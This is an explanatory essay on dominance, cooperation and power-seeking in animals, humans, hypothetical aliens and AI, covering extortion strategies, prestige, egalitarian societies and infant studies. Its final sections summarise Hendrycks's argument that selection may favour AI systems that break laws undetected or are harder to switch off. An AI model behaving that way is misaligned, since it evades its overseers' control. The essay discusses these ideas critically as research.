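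### Cooperation that depends on dominance

Cleaner wrasses often work in pairs, a male with a smaller female. If one bites the client, it alone gets the mucus, but both lose the client. *The Neurobiology of Mutualistic Behavior* reports that males chase females that cheat, and that clients usually get better service from a pair than from a female alone. The male uses his dominance to make the female cooperate with the client.

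Honeybee workers also force each other to cooperate, by eating each other's eggs. A queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters, and a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to most other workers' sons. In 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees and nine species of wasp, and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species that destroyed workers' eggs more effectively. Coercion therefore helps to explain why so few workers now breed, although relatedness may explain how worker castes began.

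Among meerkats and naked mole-rats, most of the coercion comes from one female. A dominant female meerkat produces most of the pups in her group, and other members guard and feed them. She may kill the pups of subordinate females, and while pregnant she often drives these females out of the group. Andrew Young and colleagues reported in 2006 that the evicted females had higher levels of stress hormones, conceived less often and were more likely to miscarry. A naked mole-rat colony usually has a single breeding female, the queen, who shoves her workers. Hudson Reeve found in 1992 that queens shoved large and distantly related workers more, and that these workers, which tended to be lazier, worked harder after being shoved. If the queen dies, other females may fight to the death to replace her.

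Animals also cooperate to gain rank. Female bonobos form coalitions against males, and female spotted hyenas use allies to rise above other females. In 2019, Eli Strauss and Kay Holekamp analysed 27 years of hyena observations. Most hyenas kept the rank they inherited from their mothers, but those that repeatedly joined forces with their closest allies were more likely to move up, and a small rise could benefit their descendants for generations. Subordinates can also form alliances to restrain the top-ranked animal, as people do with would-be rulers, so alliances may make a hierarchy either steeper or flatter.

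Dominance persists even among vampire bats. *Social Grooming in Bats* describes groups of 8 to 12 females that groom each other far more than other bats do, in a roost that one dominant male defends against his rivals. Cooperation has not replaced dominance in any of these species, but it affects how animals use their dominance. For example, a dominant meerkat that permanently drove out all her subordinates would have nobody to guard her pups.

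### Cooperating against other groups

Male chimpanzees compete for rank within their community, but they also patrol its borders together. If they find a lone male from a neighbouring community, they may kill him. John Mitani, David Watts and Sylvia Amsler reported in 2010 that researchers at Ngogo in Uganda had witnessed 18 fatal attacks in ten years. Most of the victims came from an area to the northeast, which the Ngogo chimpanzees then began to use, enlarging their territory by 22%. Brian Wood and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Ngogo females had 37 infants in the three years after the expansion, compared with 15 in the three years before, and that far fewer of the infants died. The evidence comes from one community, but it suggests how selection could favour cooperation in killing.

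Argentine ants do something similar on a larger scale. In California they form supercolonies of many nests, whose workers mix freely and do not fight each other. Where two supercolonies meet, they fight continually. Melissa Thomas and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about 15 million ants had died along a few kilometres of border in six months. Cooperating within a group and fighting outsiders evidently doesn't require much intelligence.

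Neither species rules over the neighbours it defeats. The Ngogo chimpanzees took their neighbours' land and fruit trees, much as grey squirrels took over woods from red squirrels, and nothing suggests that the chimpanzees wanted the former occupants to obey them. Peace within a group is therefore a poor guide to how its members will treat outsiders, and an attack on outsiders is not evidence that the attackers want to dominate them.

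### Extortion and generosity

Kin selection, reciprocity and partner choice can all work without much intelligence. But a clever player might do better than tit for tat by finding ways to exploit others. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player enforce "a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards" (quoted in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, 2013).

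With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, an extortioner can cooperate with a probability of 60% after the opponent has cooperated, and never after the opponent has defected. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner gains 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 per round on average, and the opponent gains 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. If the opponent cooperates only half of the time, these figures fall to 1.2 and 0.4. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner gets three times as much in the long run. The opponent maximises its own gain by cooperating every time, although this raises the extortioner's gain even more.

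But extortioners do badly against each other. They soon reach a round in which both defect, and from then on neither ever cooperates again. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what happens in a population, where such encounters matter. They found that the successful strategies were generous ones, which always return cooperation and punish defection only mildly. One example is a player that always cooperates after its opponent has cooperated, and cooperates with a probability of 20% after a defection. The average gains per round in a long game are:

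| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| An extortioner gets | 0 | 0.92 |
| A generous player gets | 0.31 | 2 |

A generous player scores 0.31 against an extortioner, who scores 0.92. In a large population, however, generous players score higher on average whatever the mixture, because a generous player scores more than an extortioner would against either kind of opponent. In a population of two, the extortioner plays only the generous player and so scores higher. This agrees with Stewart and Plotkin's finding that extortion succeeds only in very small populations.

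To test this more widely, Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that began with extortionate strategies. Players copied those who were doing better, and new strategies appeared at random. The populations moved towards generosity. In other simulations, any strategy that depended only on the previous round could appear. Except in very small populations, players then spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as chance would predict. However, for strategies like the one in the table, their conditions imply that a population of 100 can resist every invader only if its members forgive no more than about 28% of defections.

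Extortion can still succeed under other conditions. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) considers two populations whose members play only against members of the other. The population that evolves more slowly can extort the other, because the faster one adapts by giving in. According to *The Art of War*, strategies like Press and Dyson's can also do well if players can tell what type of opponent they face. An extortioner could then cooperate with other extortioners and exploit everyone else, which removes its main weakness.

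Recognising opponents takes memory, so intelligence might help exploiters, but it might equally help cooperators keep exploiters out. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) ran simulations with 164 strategies in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* and found that strategies with long memories did well. Some evolved a "handshake", an opening series of moves by which copies of the same strategy recognised each other and resisted invaders. The best strategy depends heavily on the opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments among 195 strategies in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and found none that did well across all of them.

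People do not always give in to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) summarises an early experiment in which extortionate strategies beat their human opponents but earned less than generous strategies. People cooperated only half as often with extortioners. In the 2015 experiment, where the games were longer and people knew that they were playing against a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. Both results make sense if people resent an unfair human opponent. In the example above, refusing to cooperate would reduce the victim's gain by 0.8 per round but the extortioner's by 2.4, so a victim willing to accept a smaller gain in order to punish the extortioner can make extortion unprofitable.

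### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested this with students at the University of Warwick. The students first took the Raven test, in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later they played repeated games for money, with high and low scorers in separate sessions. They did not know how the researchers had formed the groups, and they played each repeated game with a new anonymous partner.

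In the main game, two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who defected got 25 each. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another. The high scorers and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. Proto and colleagues found that by the end, the high scorers were cooperating in 80–90% of choices and the low scorers in about 40%. They estimated that 44% of the low scorers and 4% of the high scorers were defecting constantly in the last five games.

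The high scorers do not seem to have been kinder, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. But low scorers acted less consistently. They were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but put later rounds at risk. High scorers punished defection at least as reliably as low scorers did. In games without this short-term temptation, the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they kept to an agreement once they had reached it.

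High scorers also cooperated less when another round was less likely. With a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. The payoffs help explain this. With a 75% chance of another round, tit for tat earns more than constant defection if more than about 16% of the other players also use it. With a 50% chance, that threshold rises to 38%, which makes cooperating much riskier.

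The experiment is also limited because all the participants were students, the average payment was about £20, and the Raven test measures only one kind of reasoning. A more important limit for the question of dominance is that the players had equal power. Nobody could take a partner's earnings by force or threaten anything worse than defection. When high and low scorers played in the same sessions, their earnings converged, so the high scorers do not seem to have exploited the others, though the game gave them few means of doing so.

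In a later experiment in Heidelberg, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that mixing high and low scorers raised cooperation overall. Low scorers earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, while high scorers earned less. High scorers also became harsher in mixed groups and were slower to resume cooperation after a partner defected. Proto and colleagues think they were responding to their partners' mistakes, since forgiving someone who keeps making them lowers a player's earnings.

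Players in these experiments did not know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) told some players their own score and their partner's approximate score. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who knew they had the higher score were less likely to begin by cooperating.

Another game in the same experiment is closer to a contest over who gets their way. Two players must agree on one of two outcomes or get nothing. One outcome pays the first player 48 points and the second 25, and the other reverses these payoffs, so they can share the gains fairly by taking turns. Lambrecht and colleagues found that when scores were visible, the higher scorer insisted on their preferred outcome more often. This did not make the higher scorer more successful, because the pair also failed to agree more often, but the lower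 scorer got their preferred outcome less often. When the less favoured player would get only 12 points instead of 25, higher scorers no longer insisted and tended to concede. Their behaviour therefore depended on what they expected the other player to accept, as it would if they wanted points, whether or not they also enjoyed getting their way.

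## How strong is the wish to dominate in humans?

The wish to dominate is harder to detect in humans than in other animals, because people can rise in rank without making anyone submit. Male chimpanzees rise mostly by fighting, threatening and recruiting allies. People can rise in these ways too, but also by being good at something others want to learn.

In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that dominance and prestige are separate routes to high rank. Humans share the dominance route with other animals. Prestige became important when people began to depend on skills that nobody could work out alone, such as making poisoned arrows. A novice who copies the best hunter saves years of trial and error, so novices compete for his company and offer him favours and deference in return. Unlike meat, his skill can be shared without being used up.

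Chen Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, describe how rank based on dominance differs in practice from rank based on prestige. People avoid those they fear and approach those they respect. Dominant people tend to take over conversations, exaggerate their own contributions and lower the pitch of their voices. Prestigious people more often praise others, play down their own importance and invite criticism.

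Psychologists who study the two routes to rank use "dominance" to mean gaining rank through fear, whether or not the person has a dominance motive.

### Fear and respect among strangers

Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, tested whether both routes, dominance and prestige, work within the same group. They placed 191 Canadian students in 36 single-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first ranked 15 objects, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The groups then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and a good answer earned each member $5. Afterwards the students rated each other's dominance on statements such as "I am afraid of him/her" and prestige on statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

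The researchers measured actual influence by comparing each student's private ranking with the group's final one. If a student had put the oxygen first and the group put it third, the difference for that object was two. The smaller the total difference over all 15 objects, the more influence the student seemed to have had. The correlations with the group members' ratings were:

| | Dominance | Prestige |
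|---|---|---|
| Influence, according to group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, according to outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness to the final ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Being likeable, according to group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Students could therefore gain influence through either fear or respect, and fear worked even though it didn't make them likeable. Dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated, so they were distinct qualities. But each had a correlation of only 0.17 with how closely the final ranking matched students' own, and so accounted for about 3% of the variation. Forceful people may also have looked more influential than they were.

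The dominance in this experiment was also mild. Students rated each other an average of 2.3 for dominance on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.9 for prestige, and they had little to threaten each other with. Observers used a video to rate how "bossy and pushy" each student was, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.11 with the final ranking, which could have been due to chance.

### Does coercion work outside the laboratory?

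Some researchers think that coercion contributes little to human rank. In *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss analysed the opinions of people in a range of large societies about which traits affect status. After they allowed for traits that benefit others, being able and willing to harm people seemed to have little or no effect on status.

Chen Zeng and colleagues reply that the survey's wording made people think of prestige. Some translations of the word for influence meant "reputation" or even "prestige". The ratings for harmful and beneficial traits were also so closely correlated that their effects were hard to separate. Reanalyses that tried to correct for this found that dominance played an important role, though a smaller one than prestige.

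Cheng and Henrich helped develop the theory of two routes, so they are not neutral judges. But their objections are specific, and people's opinions are a weak guide to what gives someone influence. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which married people thought that talking in an accommodating way would increase their influence, but those who talked that way tended to have less say in decisions.

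Observations of real groups are more useful. Chen Zeng and colleagues describe a study of more than 350 business students who worked in small teams for a month. Students whose teammates considered them dominant at the start had more influence at the end, even after allowing for their initial influence. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, physically strong men more often get their way in disputes, but they don't receive more respect. Others probably yield to them because these men could hurt them in a fight.

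The review also cites a 2020 study by Cameron Anderson and colleagues, who followed people into their careers for about 14 years. Aggressive and domineering behaviour predicted more power at work. But the researchers concluded that selfish, combative people did not gain more power overall. These people intimidated others more, which helped them, but they were also less generous, which held them back about as much.

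### Followers who dominate their leaders

In some societies, hardly anyone manages to rule by coercion. Many hunter-gatherers live in small bands without chiefs, where a man who gives orders risks ridicule. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that dominance persists in such societies, but that the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead too forcefully. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

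Anthropologists had usually explained this equality by circumstances. For example, nomads cannot carry much property, and scattered food is hard to monopolise. Boehm objected that egalitarian societies also exist among gardeners and herders, and in many environments. He argued that they all have fairly small local groups whose members disapprove of bossiness and act on that disapproval.

The mildest measures are criticism and mockery. When a !Kung hunter in southern Africa kills a large animal, the others complain that it is thin. One man told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young hunter who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief, so they call his meat worthless to cool his heart. If these measures fail, people may disobey a would-be leader, abandon him or drive him out.

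They may also kill him. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints several of Boehm's examples. !Kung communities sometimes executed extremely aggressive men. In Australia, the Iliaura handed over a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" to a vengeance party from another people. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one person could kill a bully by stealth with little risk.

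Boehm concluded that people in these societies have tendencies to dominate but hold each other in check. Teaching notes on his work from SIUE, a university in Illinois, sum up the attitude as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." This would explain why equality takes constant effort and why hierarchies can return quickly. In a passage reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm writes of the "potentially explosive political tension" in such a society.

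The killings and the mockery are good evidence that some people try to dominate others, but not that everyone wants to, because a group may use such measures to restrain only a few members. Even the executed men may have used force to get other people's food or wives, without caring about rank. The followers' behaviour mainly shows that they dislike being ruled, which does not require any wish to rule others.

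Other critics doubt that human ancestors were as uniformly egalitarian as Boehm thought. On the north-west coast of North America, peoples who lived by fishing and gathering had nobles, commoners and slaves. Their salmon runs were rich, families could control the best fishing places, and the catch could last through the winter. About 34,000 years ago, at Sungir in Russia, people buried two children with thousands of ivory beads, which may indicate inherited rank. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that ancient societies varied too widely for today's nomadic bands to represent them all.

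These objections weaken the claim that people lived as equals for hundreds of thousands of years, but not the evidence that some recent societies deliberately restrain bullies. The fishing peoples also had something worth monopolising and could defend it, which are conditions that favour hierarchy in other animals. Even in egalitarian societies, the equality Boehm described was mainly among adult men.

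### Did killing tyrants make people tamer?

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks that such executions changed human nature. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he distinguishes reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or frustration, from proactive aggression, which is planned. Compared with chimpanzees, people show little reactive aggression towards members of their own group but are very capable of planned violence. Wrangham suggests that language allowed weaker men to agree to kill a bully with little danger to themselves. If they did so over thousands of generations, men with violent tempers would have left fewer descendants.

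In theory, even rare executions could make a violent temper much less common. Suppose that 10% of people have a violent temper that passes simply from parent to child, and that executions leave them with 2% fewer surviving children than other people. After 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, only about 1.5% of people would have it. Real temperaments depend on many genes and on upbringing, so they wouldn't change as simply as this.

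Wrangham sees evidence in human skulls for his hypothesis that humans became less aggressive as groups executed bullies. Modern humans have smaller faces and less prominent brow ridges than earlier humans, and domesticated animals often have shorter faces than their wild relatives. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, foxes that researchers bred for tameness also developed floppy ears and patches of white fur. In 2020, however, Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that these foxes came from fur farms where some of the traits already existed, and they questioned whether domestication produces a consistent set of changes. Human faces could also have shrunk for other reasons, such as softer food, and nobody knows how often people executed bullies 100,000 years ago.

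Evidence from recent societies also complicates the hypothesis. Chen Zeng and colleagues reanalysed data from a collection of 46 studies in 33 non-industrial societies and found that physically formidable men tended to have more surviving children, with an effect of 0.18 on a scale close to that of a correlation. The effect was 0.30 for hunting skill, which usually brings prestige. Strength is a crude measure of dominance because a strong man may be gentle. But if using strength against others brought men more children on average, selection would have favoured some domineering behaviour despite the executions.

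Wrangham's hypothesis is about temper, so even if it is correct, it would not imply that the wish to dominate has weakened. A coalition is most likely to kill someone who bullies people openly. A patient man who wants just as much power but wins allies first might escape, or might lead the coalition himself.

### What infants expect and whom they prefer

If the human interest in dominance is partly innate, it might appear before children have learned much about society. In 2011 Lotte Thomsen and colleagues showed infants a cartoon of two blocks with faces, one large and one small, that needed to cross a platform in opposite directions. The blocks bumped into each other until one bowed and moved aside. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way than when the small one did, which suggests it surprised them. Eight-month-olds showed no such difference.

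Chen Zeng and colleagues report that later experiments found similar expectations in infants as young as six to ten months. Before their first birthday, infants also seem to expect hierarchies to be linear. These abilities resemble those of the ravens and jays that keep track of rank. In both infants and birds, they are useful whether or not the individual wants to be at the top.

Researchers have also tested whether infants and apes prefer characters who help others or characters who hinder them. In 2018 Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare showed bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo a cartoon in which a shape struggled to climb a hill. One character helped it up and another pushed it down. They then offered the apes pieces of apple under paper cut-outs of the two characters, and adult bonobos more often chose the one that had hindered the climber. In another test, one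 person returned a toy that someone had dropped and another snatched it away, and the bonobos preferred the one who snatched it. Krupenye and Hare suggested that bonobos took the hinderers to be dominant and therefore useful allies.

Human infants seemed to have the opposite preference. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in 2007 that most six- and ten-month-olds who watched a similar scene with wooden shapes reached for the helper. Hamlin and Wynn also showed nine-month-olds puppets that helped or hindered someone trying to open a box, and 75% of the infants chose the helper, according to *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015). If these results held, humans would differ in this preference from one of their closest relatives before they could speak.

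But other laboratories could not repeat them reliably. Salvadori and colleagues failed twice with the box scene. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested the hill scene with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. In the largest test, run by the ManyBabies consortium, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues analysed results on the hill scene from 567 infants in 37 laboratories. Of those who saw a character trying to climb the hill, 49% chose the helper.

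The preference may still exist in a weaker form or appear later. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at the helper in a scene with a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. Ashley Thomas and colleagues found in 2018 that toddlers of about two preferred a puppet that won because its opponent yielded, but avoided one that won by knocking its opponent over. This looks more like attraction to respected individuals than to bullies. It also differs from the bonobos' choices, although the bonobos were adults and saw different scenes.

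Toddlers do, however, use force themselves. Chen Zeng and colleagues note that kicking, biting and angry outbursts peak at ages two and three in many cultures, and that children as young as two form linear hierarchies. Physical aggression declines from age four or five, as children learn social norms and get better at controlling their impulses. At the same time, they become more concerned with fairness. Older children still dominate each other, but more often through ridicule, gossip or exclusion.

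Many children also combine coercion with charm. In a German study of 8- to 11-year-olds, the psychologist Patricia Hawley gave pairs of children one attractive toy. Some got more time with it by offering help and advice, and others did equally well by grabbing it or by pushing or insulting the other child. In related work, Hawley found that children who used both methods were the most successful. This shows that coercion can be useful, but the children presumably wanted the toy rather than dominance itself.

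### Do people want power for its own sake?

*Dominance and Prestige* says the desire for high rank may be as basic as the need to belong, citing a 2015 review by Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland. But that review defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so it is mainly evidence that people want prestige, and they can want that without wanting to control the people who admire them.

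Many people who seek power seem to want it so that others cannot control them. In 2016 Joris Lammers and colleagues reported nine studies, from Europe, the United States and India, that distinguished between influence over others and autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. People wanted power more if they associated it with autonomy, but associating it with influence made no clear difference. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also reduced their desire for more power.

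The second finding can be interpreted another way. Food reduces hunger, but gaining influence may not reduce the wish for it, just as applause may not reduce a performer's wish for applause. Some people may also be reluctant to tell a researcher that they enjoy controlling others, since it sounds worse than wanting independence.

Experiments with money avoid some of this reluctance. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in 2014 that people would give up some expected earnings to keep a decision in their own hands. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel later concluded that people did this mostly because they disliked having someone else interfere in their affairs. This agrees with Lammers and colleagues.

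Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman found something closer to a dominance motive in *Preferences for Power* (2020). In their experiment, people could accept a lower payment in exchange for deciding how much another participant received. A substantial fraction did so, even though it brought them no further benefit. Pikulina and Tergiman argue that kindness, spite and confusion don't explain this choice, and that people valued the power more when they had more discretion over the other person's payment.

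Some participants paid for control that brought them nothing else, which suggests that at least some humans have a mild dominance motive. This kind of evidence is still missing for mice. But the sums were small, many participants showed no such preference, and deciding a stranger's payment once is very different from ruling over people who resist.

Personality research likewise suggests that people vary widely. In 1997 James King and Aurelio José Figueredo found that dominance was the broadest dimension in people's ratings of chimpanzees' personalities. Dominance is not one of the five main dimensions in the standard model of human personality, and its nearest equivalent, assertiveness, is only one part of extraversion. Dominance may be less important in people, or it may be obscured because people describe the same behaviour differently in humans, for example by calling a chimpanzee that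 charges about "dominant" but a man who does so "childish".

Men score somewhat higher than women on most measures of dominance, but the two sexes overlap considerably. Part of the difference may arise because women who want power have more reason than men to hide it. In the moon-landing experiment, dominance was about equally effective for men and women. But Chen Zeng and colleagues report that women found dominant women less likeable, with a correlation of −0.24, while dominant men faced little or no such penalty.

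### Are power-seekers less intelligent?

LeCun's remark that the cleverest people are seldom in charge is about who gets power, which is easier to study than who wants it. In 2004 Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined results from 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, counting both becoming a leader and being good at it as leadership. The correlation was much higher when researchers used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence instead of test scores, perhaps because people assume that leaders are clever.

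LeCun's remark can be true even though intelligence helps people become leaders. Suppose ten people choose a leader, and intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.27 between them. The most intelligent of the ten would then lead roughly one time in five. This is almost twice as often as by chance, but the leader would still usually be someone else.

Later studies are consistent with this. In 2018 Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used Swedish military tests, which men took at about 18, to examine who became a chief executive. The typical head of a large company had scored higher than about 83% of men, but Sweden had far more men with such scores than it had large companies. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton found that managers with an IQ of about 120 received the best ratings for leadership, and those with higher IQs received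 lower ratings. Colleagues might find very intelligent managers harder to follow, although the study included few people with extremely high scores.

Clever people may gain power without wanting it more than others do. A company may promote its best engineer, for example, when she would rather have stayed in the workshop. In a 2001 study of military recruits and students in Singapore and the United States, Kim-Yin Chan and Fritz Drasgow found that intelligence was almost unrelated to how much people wanted to lead. People may want to lead for many reasons, so this is not a direct measure of the wish to dominate. But if intelligence produced that wish, we would expect more intelligent people to be at least somewhat keener to lead.

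### Institutions, ideologies and weapons

Weapons originally made it harder to dominate people by strength, partly because a weaker person could kill a strong man with a spear while he slept. In the Hawk-Dove example, an animal that won 80% of its fights gained by attacking even an opponent that refused to yield. If poisoned arrows and ambushes reduced its chance of winning to 60%, it would lose 1.6 per fight on average.

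Rulers can regain the advantage when they control weapons their subjects lack, or can pay an army to use them. A king can rule without being stronger than his subjects, as long as his soldiers stay loyal. People who depend on their fields or live behind guarded borders also cannot leave an overbearing leader as easily as nomads can.

Institutions can also turn prestige into dominance. Chen Zeng and colleagues point out that people may gain an official position through skill and then have the power to reward and punish others. Officials who lose their colleagues' respect tend to rely more on that power. A person who rose through prestige can therefore end up ruling by fear, even if they didn't want to at the start.

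Ideologies, such as the belief that a king rules by divine will or that one group is naturally superior, can lead people to accept an order they might otherwise resist. In the 1990s Jim Sidanius, Felicia Pratto and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups. Someone may strongly support such a hierarchy without wanting to lead, and may even belong to a group near the bottom.

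Institutions can also restrain rulers, as Boehm's hunter-gatherers do. Elections, courts and term limits let people remove a leader without killing him. But institutions also give people power for reasons unrelated to how much they want it. An heir to a throne may rule millions of people because a parent has died.

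## Does a mind's origin decide whether it will want to dominate?

LeCun and Zador expect machines to have no wish to dominate because natural selection did not produce them. By the same reasoning, a mind that natural selection did produce, on this planet or any other, might well have such a wish. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain why someone might expect this even of extraterrestrials:

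1. Natural selection is the only known natural process that can produce anything as complex as a mind.
2. An extraterrestrial mind must therefore have evolved, or its makers must have, or the makers of its makers.
3. Natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, and altruism and cooperation evolve only under certain conditions.
4. So extraterrestrials will probably be selfish, competitive and hungry for power, unless they have completely left their origins behind.

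It is hard to dispute that complex minds come from natural selection in the first place. Richard Dawkins argued in 1983 that this should be true wherever there is life, since nobody knows of another natural process that builds working organs. The point about makers is also correct, but makers don't automatically pass on their own desires. Evolved primates designed the pocket calculator, which has no interest in food or rank. The argument therefore applies mainly to minds that evolved themselves.

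The weakest step is the one from competition to a competitive character. Suppose some deer digest grass a little better than others and so raise 5% more young. Their descendants will eventually replace all the others, even if no deer ever fights over grass. Biologists call this competition, but it doesn't require any animal to want to beat another. A dominance motive is more likely to evolve under conditions that favour hierarchies, and not every species lives under them. Lionesses and female Costa Rican squirrel monkeys, for example, have no clear hierarchy.

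A species that can build spacecraft might well have met these conditions. It would need knowledge from many generations, so its members would probably live in groups, and most animal groups that biologists have examined have some kind of hierarchy. But a group might consist of clones. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule selection favours any help that adds more to the recipient's reproduction than it takes from the helper's. They would therefore have little to gain from outranking each other, though they might still treat other clonal groups as harshly as Argentine ants treat neighbouring supercolonies.

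Even a species that evolved a dominance motive might not keep it. People already use contraception, although natural selection favors reproduction, and a species that could edit its own genes might remove the dominance motive. It might instead strengthen the motive if those who controlled the editing enjoyed having power.

### What one planet can show

Life on Earth offers some evidence about life elsewhere. Insects, crustaceans and vertebrates all include species with dominance hierarchies. The last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a worm-like animal with no hierarchy, so hierarchies must have evolved separately in the two lineages. This suggests that hierarchies evolve easily, at least among animals on Earth.

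Technological intelligence, by contrast, has evolved only once that we know of, in a primate whose relatives mostly compete for rank. Suppose we initially thought the share of technological species with a dominance motive was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Finding the motive in the one species we can examine would raise our best estimate of that share from 50% to 67%, but leave a 25% chance that most technological species lack it. This calculation treats humans as a random example of a technological species, which we can't check.

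### Would extraterrestrials be hostile?

Some scientists think human behaviour is reason enough to worry about aliens. Stephen Hawking warned in a 2010 television series that a visit from aliens might turn out for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and were looking for other planets to colonise. Jared Diamond argued in 1991 that we should stop sending signals into space, given how people have treated chimpanzees and less powerful peoples. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris doubts that intelligent aliens exist, but argued in 2011 that evolution is predictable enough for them to resemble us, and that we should prepare for the worst.

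The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman were more hopeful. In 1981 they argued that societies that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy are the least likely to be aggressive conquerors, because aggressive societies with powerful weapons tend to destroy themselves first. This may be true of societies with many rival states, but an empire that had conquered all its rivals at home would also be safe from self-destruction and could be as aggressive as ever towards outsiders.

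Hawking and Diamond both base their fears on a single case, humans. Extraterrestrials could also be dangerous without wanting to rule. Hawking's nomads want a planet's resources, and its inhabitants would suffer much as red squirrels did from grey ones. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilisations destroy each other because none can be sure that another will not strike first, not because they want obedience or resources.

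### Can AI systems evolve to be selfish?

Someone who fears evolved aliens might still feel safe with machines that people design. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is a mistake, because AI systems will undergo natural selection too. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in the United States. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which together are enough for natural selection to occur:

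- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users will want AI systems for different purposes, and will give them different goals and restrictions.
- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers modify or imitate existing systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch they reuse designs and data.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. People will copy systems that are useful, but also ones that only seem useful or that are hard to switch off.

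Hendrycks gives the example of two companies. One tells its AI system never to break the law, and the other tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system can do everything the first can, and it has more ways to make a profit. If it helps its owner succeed, others will copy it, and AI systems in general can become less scrupulous without anyone intending it.

He also points out that AI generations can be very short. Suppose that one system in a thousand is slightly harder to switch off, and therefore leaves 5% more successors per generation than the others. Such systems would make up half the population after about 142 generations. That would take some 3,500 years in humans, but less than three years in software with a new version every week.

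Hendrycks doubts that the usual conditions for cooperation would protect people, since we would have little to offer a far more capable system and would not be its kin. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. But he uses "selfish" for any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A program that takes over someone's job counts as selfish even if it has no concept of humans.

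In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that selfishness in this sense does not always involve seeking power. Elephants, for instance, have evolved to be smaller and weaker in places without predators. So even if selection does make AI systems selfish, as he predicts, they won't necessarily have a dominance motive. He does expect many of them to seek power, because power would help them spread, but they could seek it without wanting it for its own sake.

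### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 argument that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In typical Darwinian evolution, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are mostly small, and nobody plans them. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many sources, including their competitors, and sometimes redesign a system completely. They also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which systems to keep.

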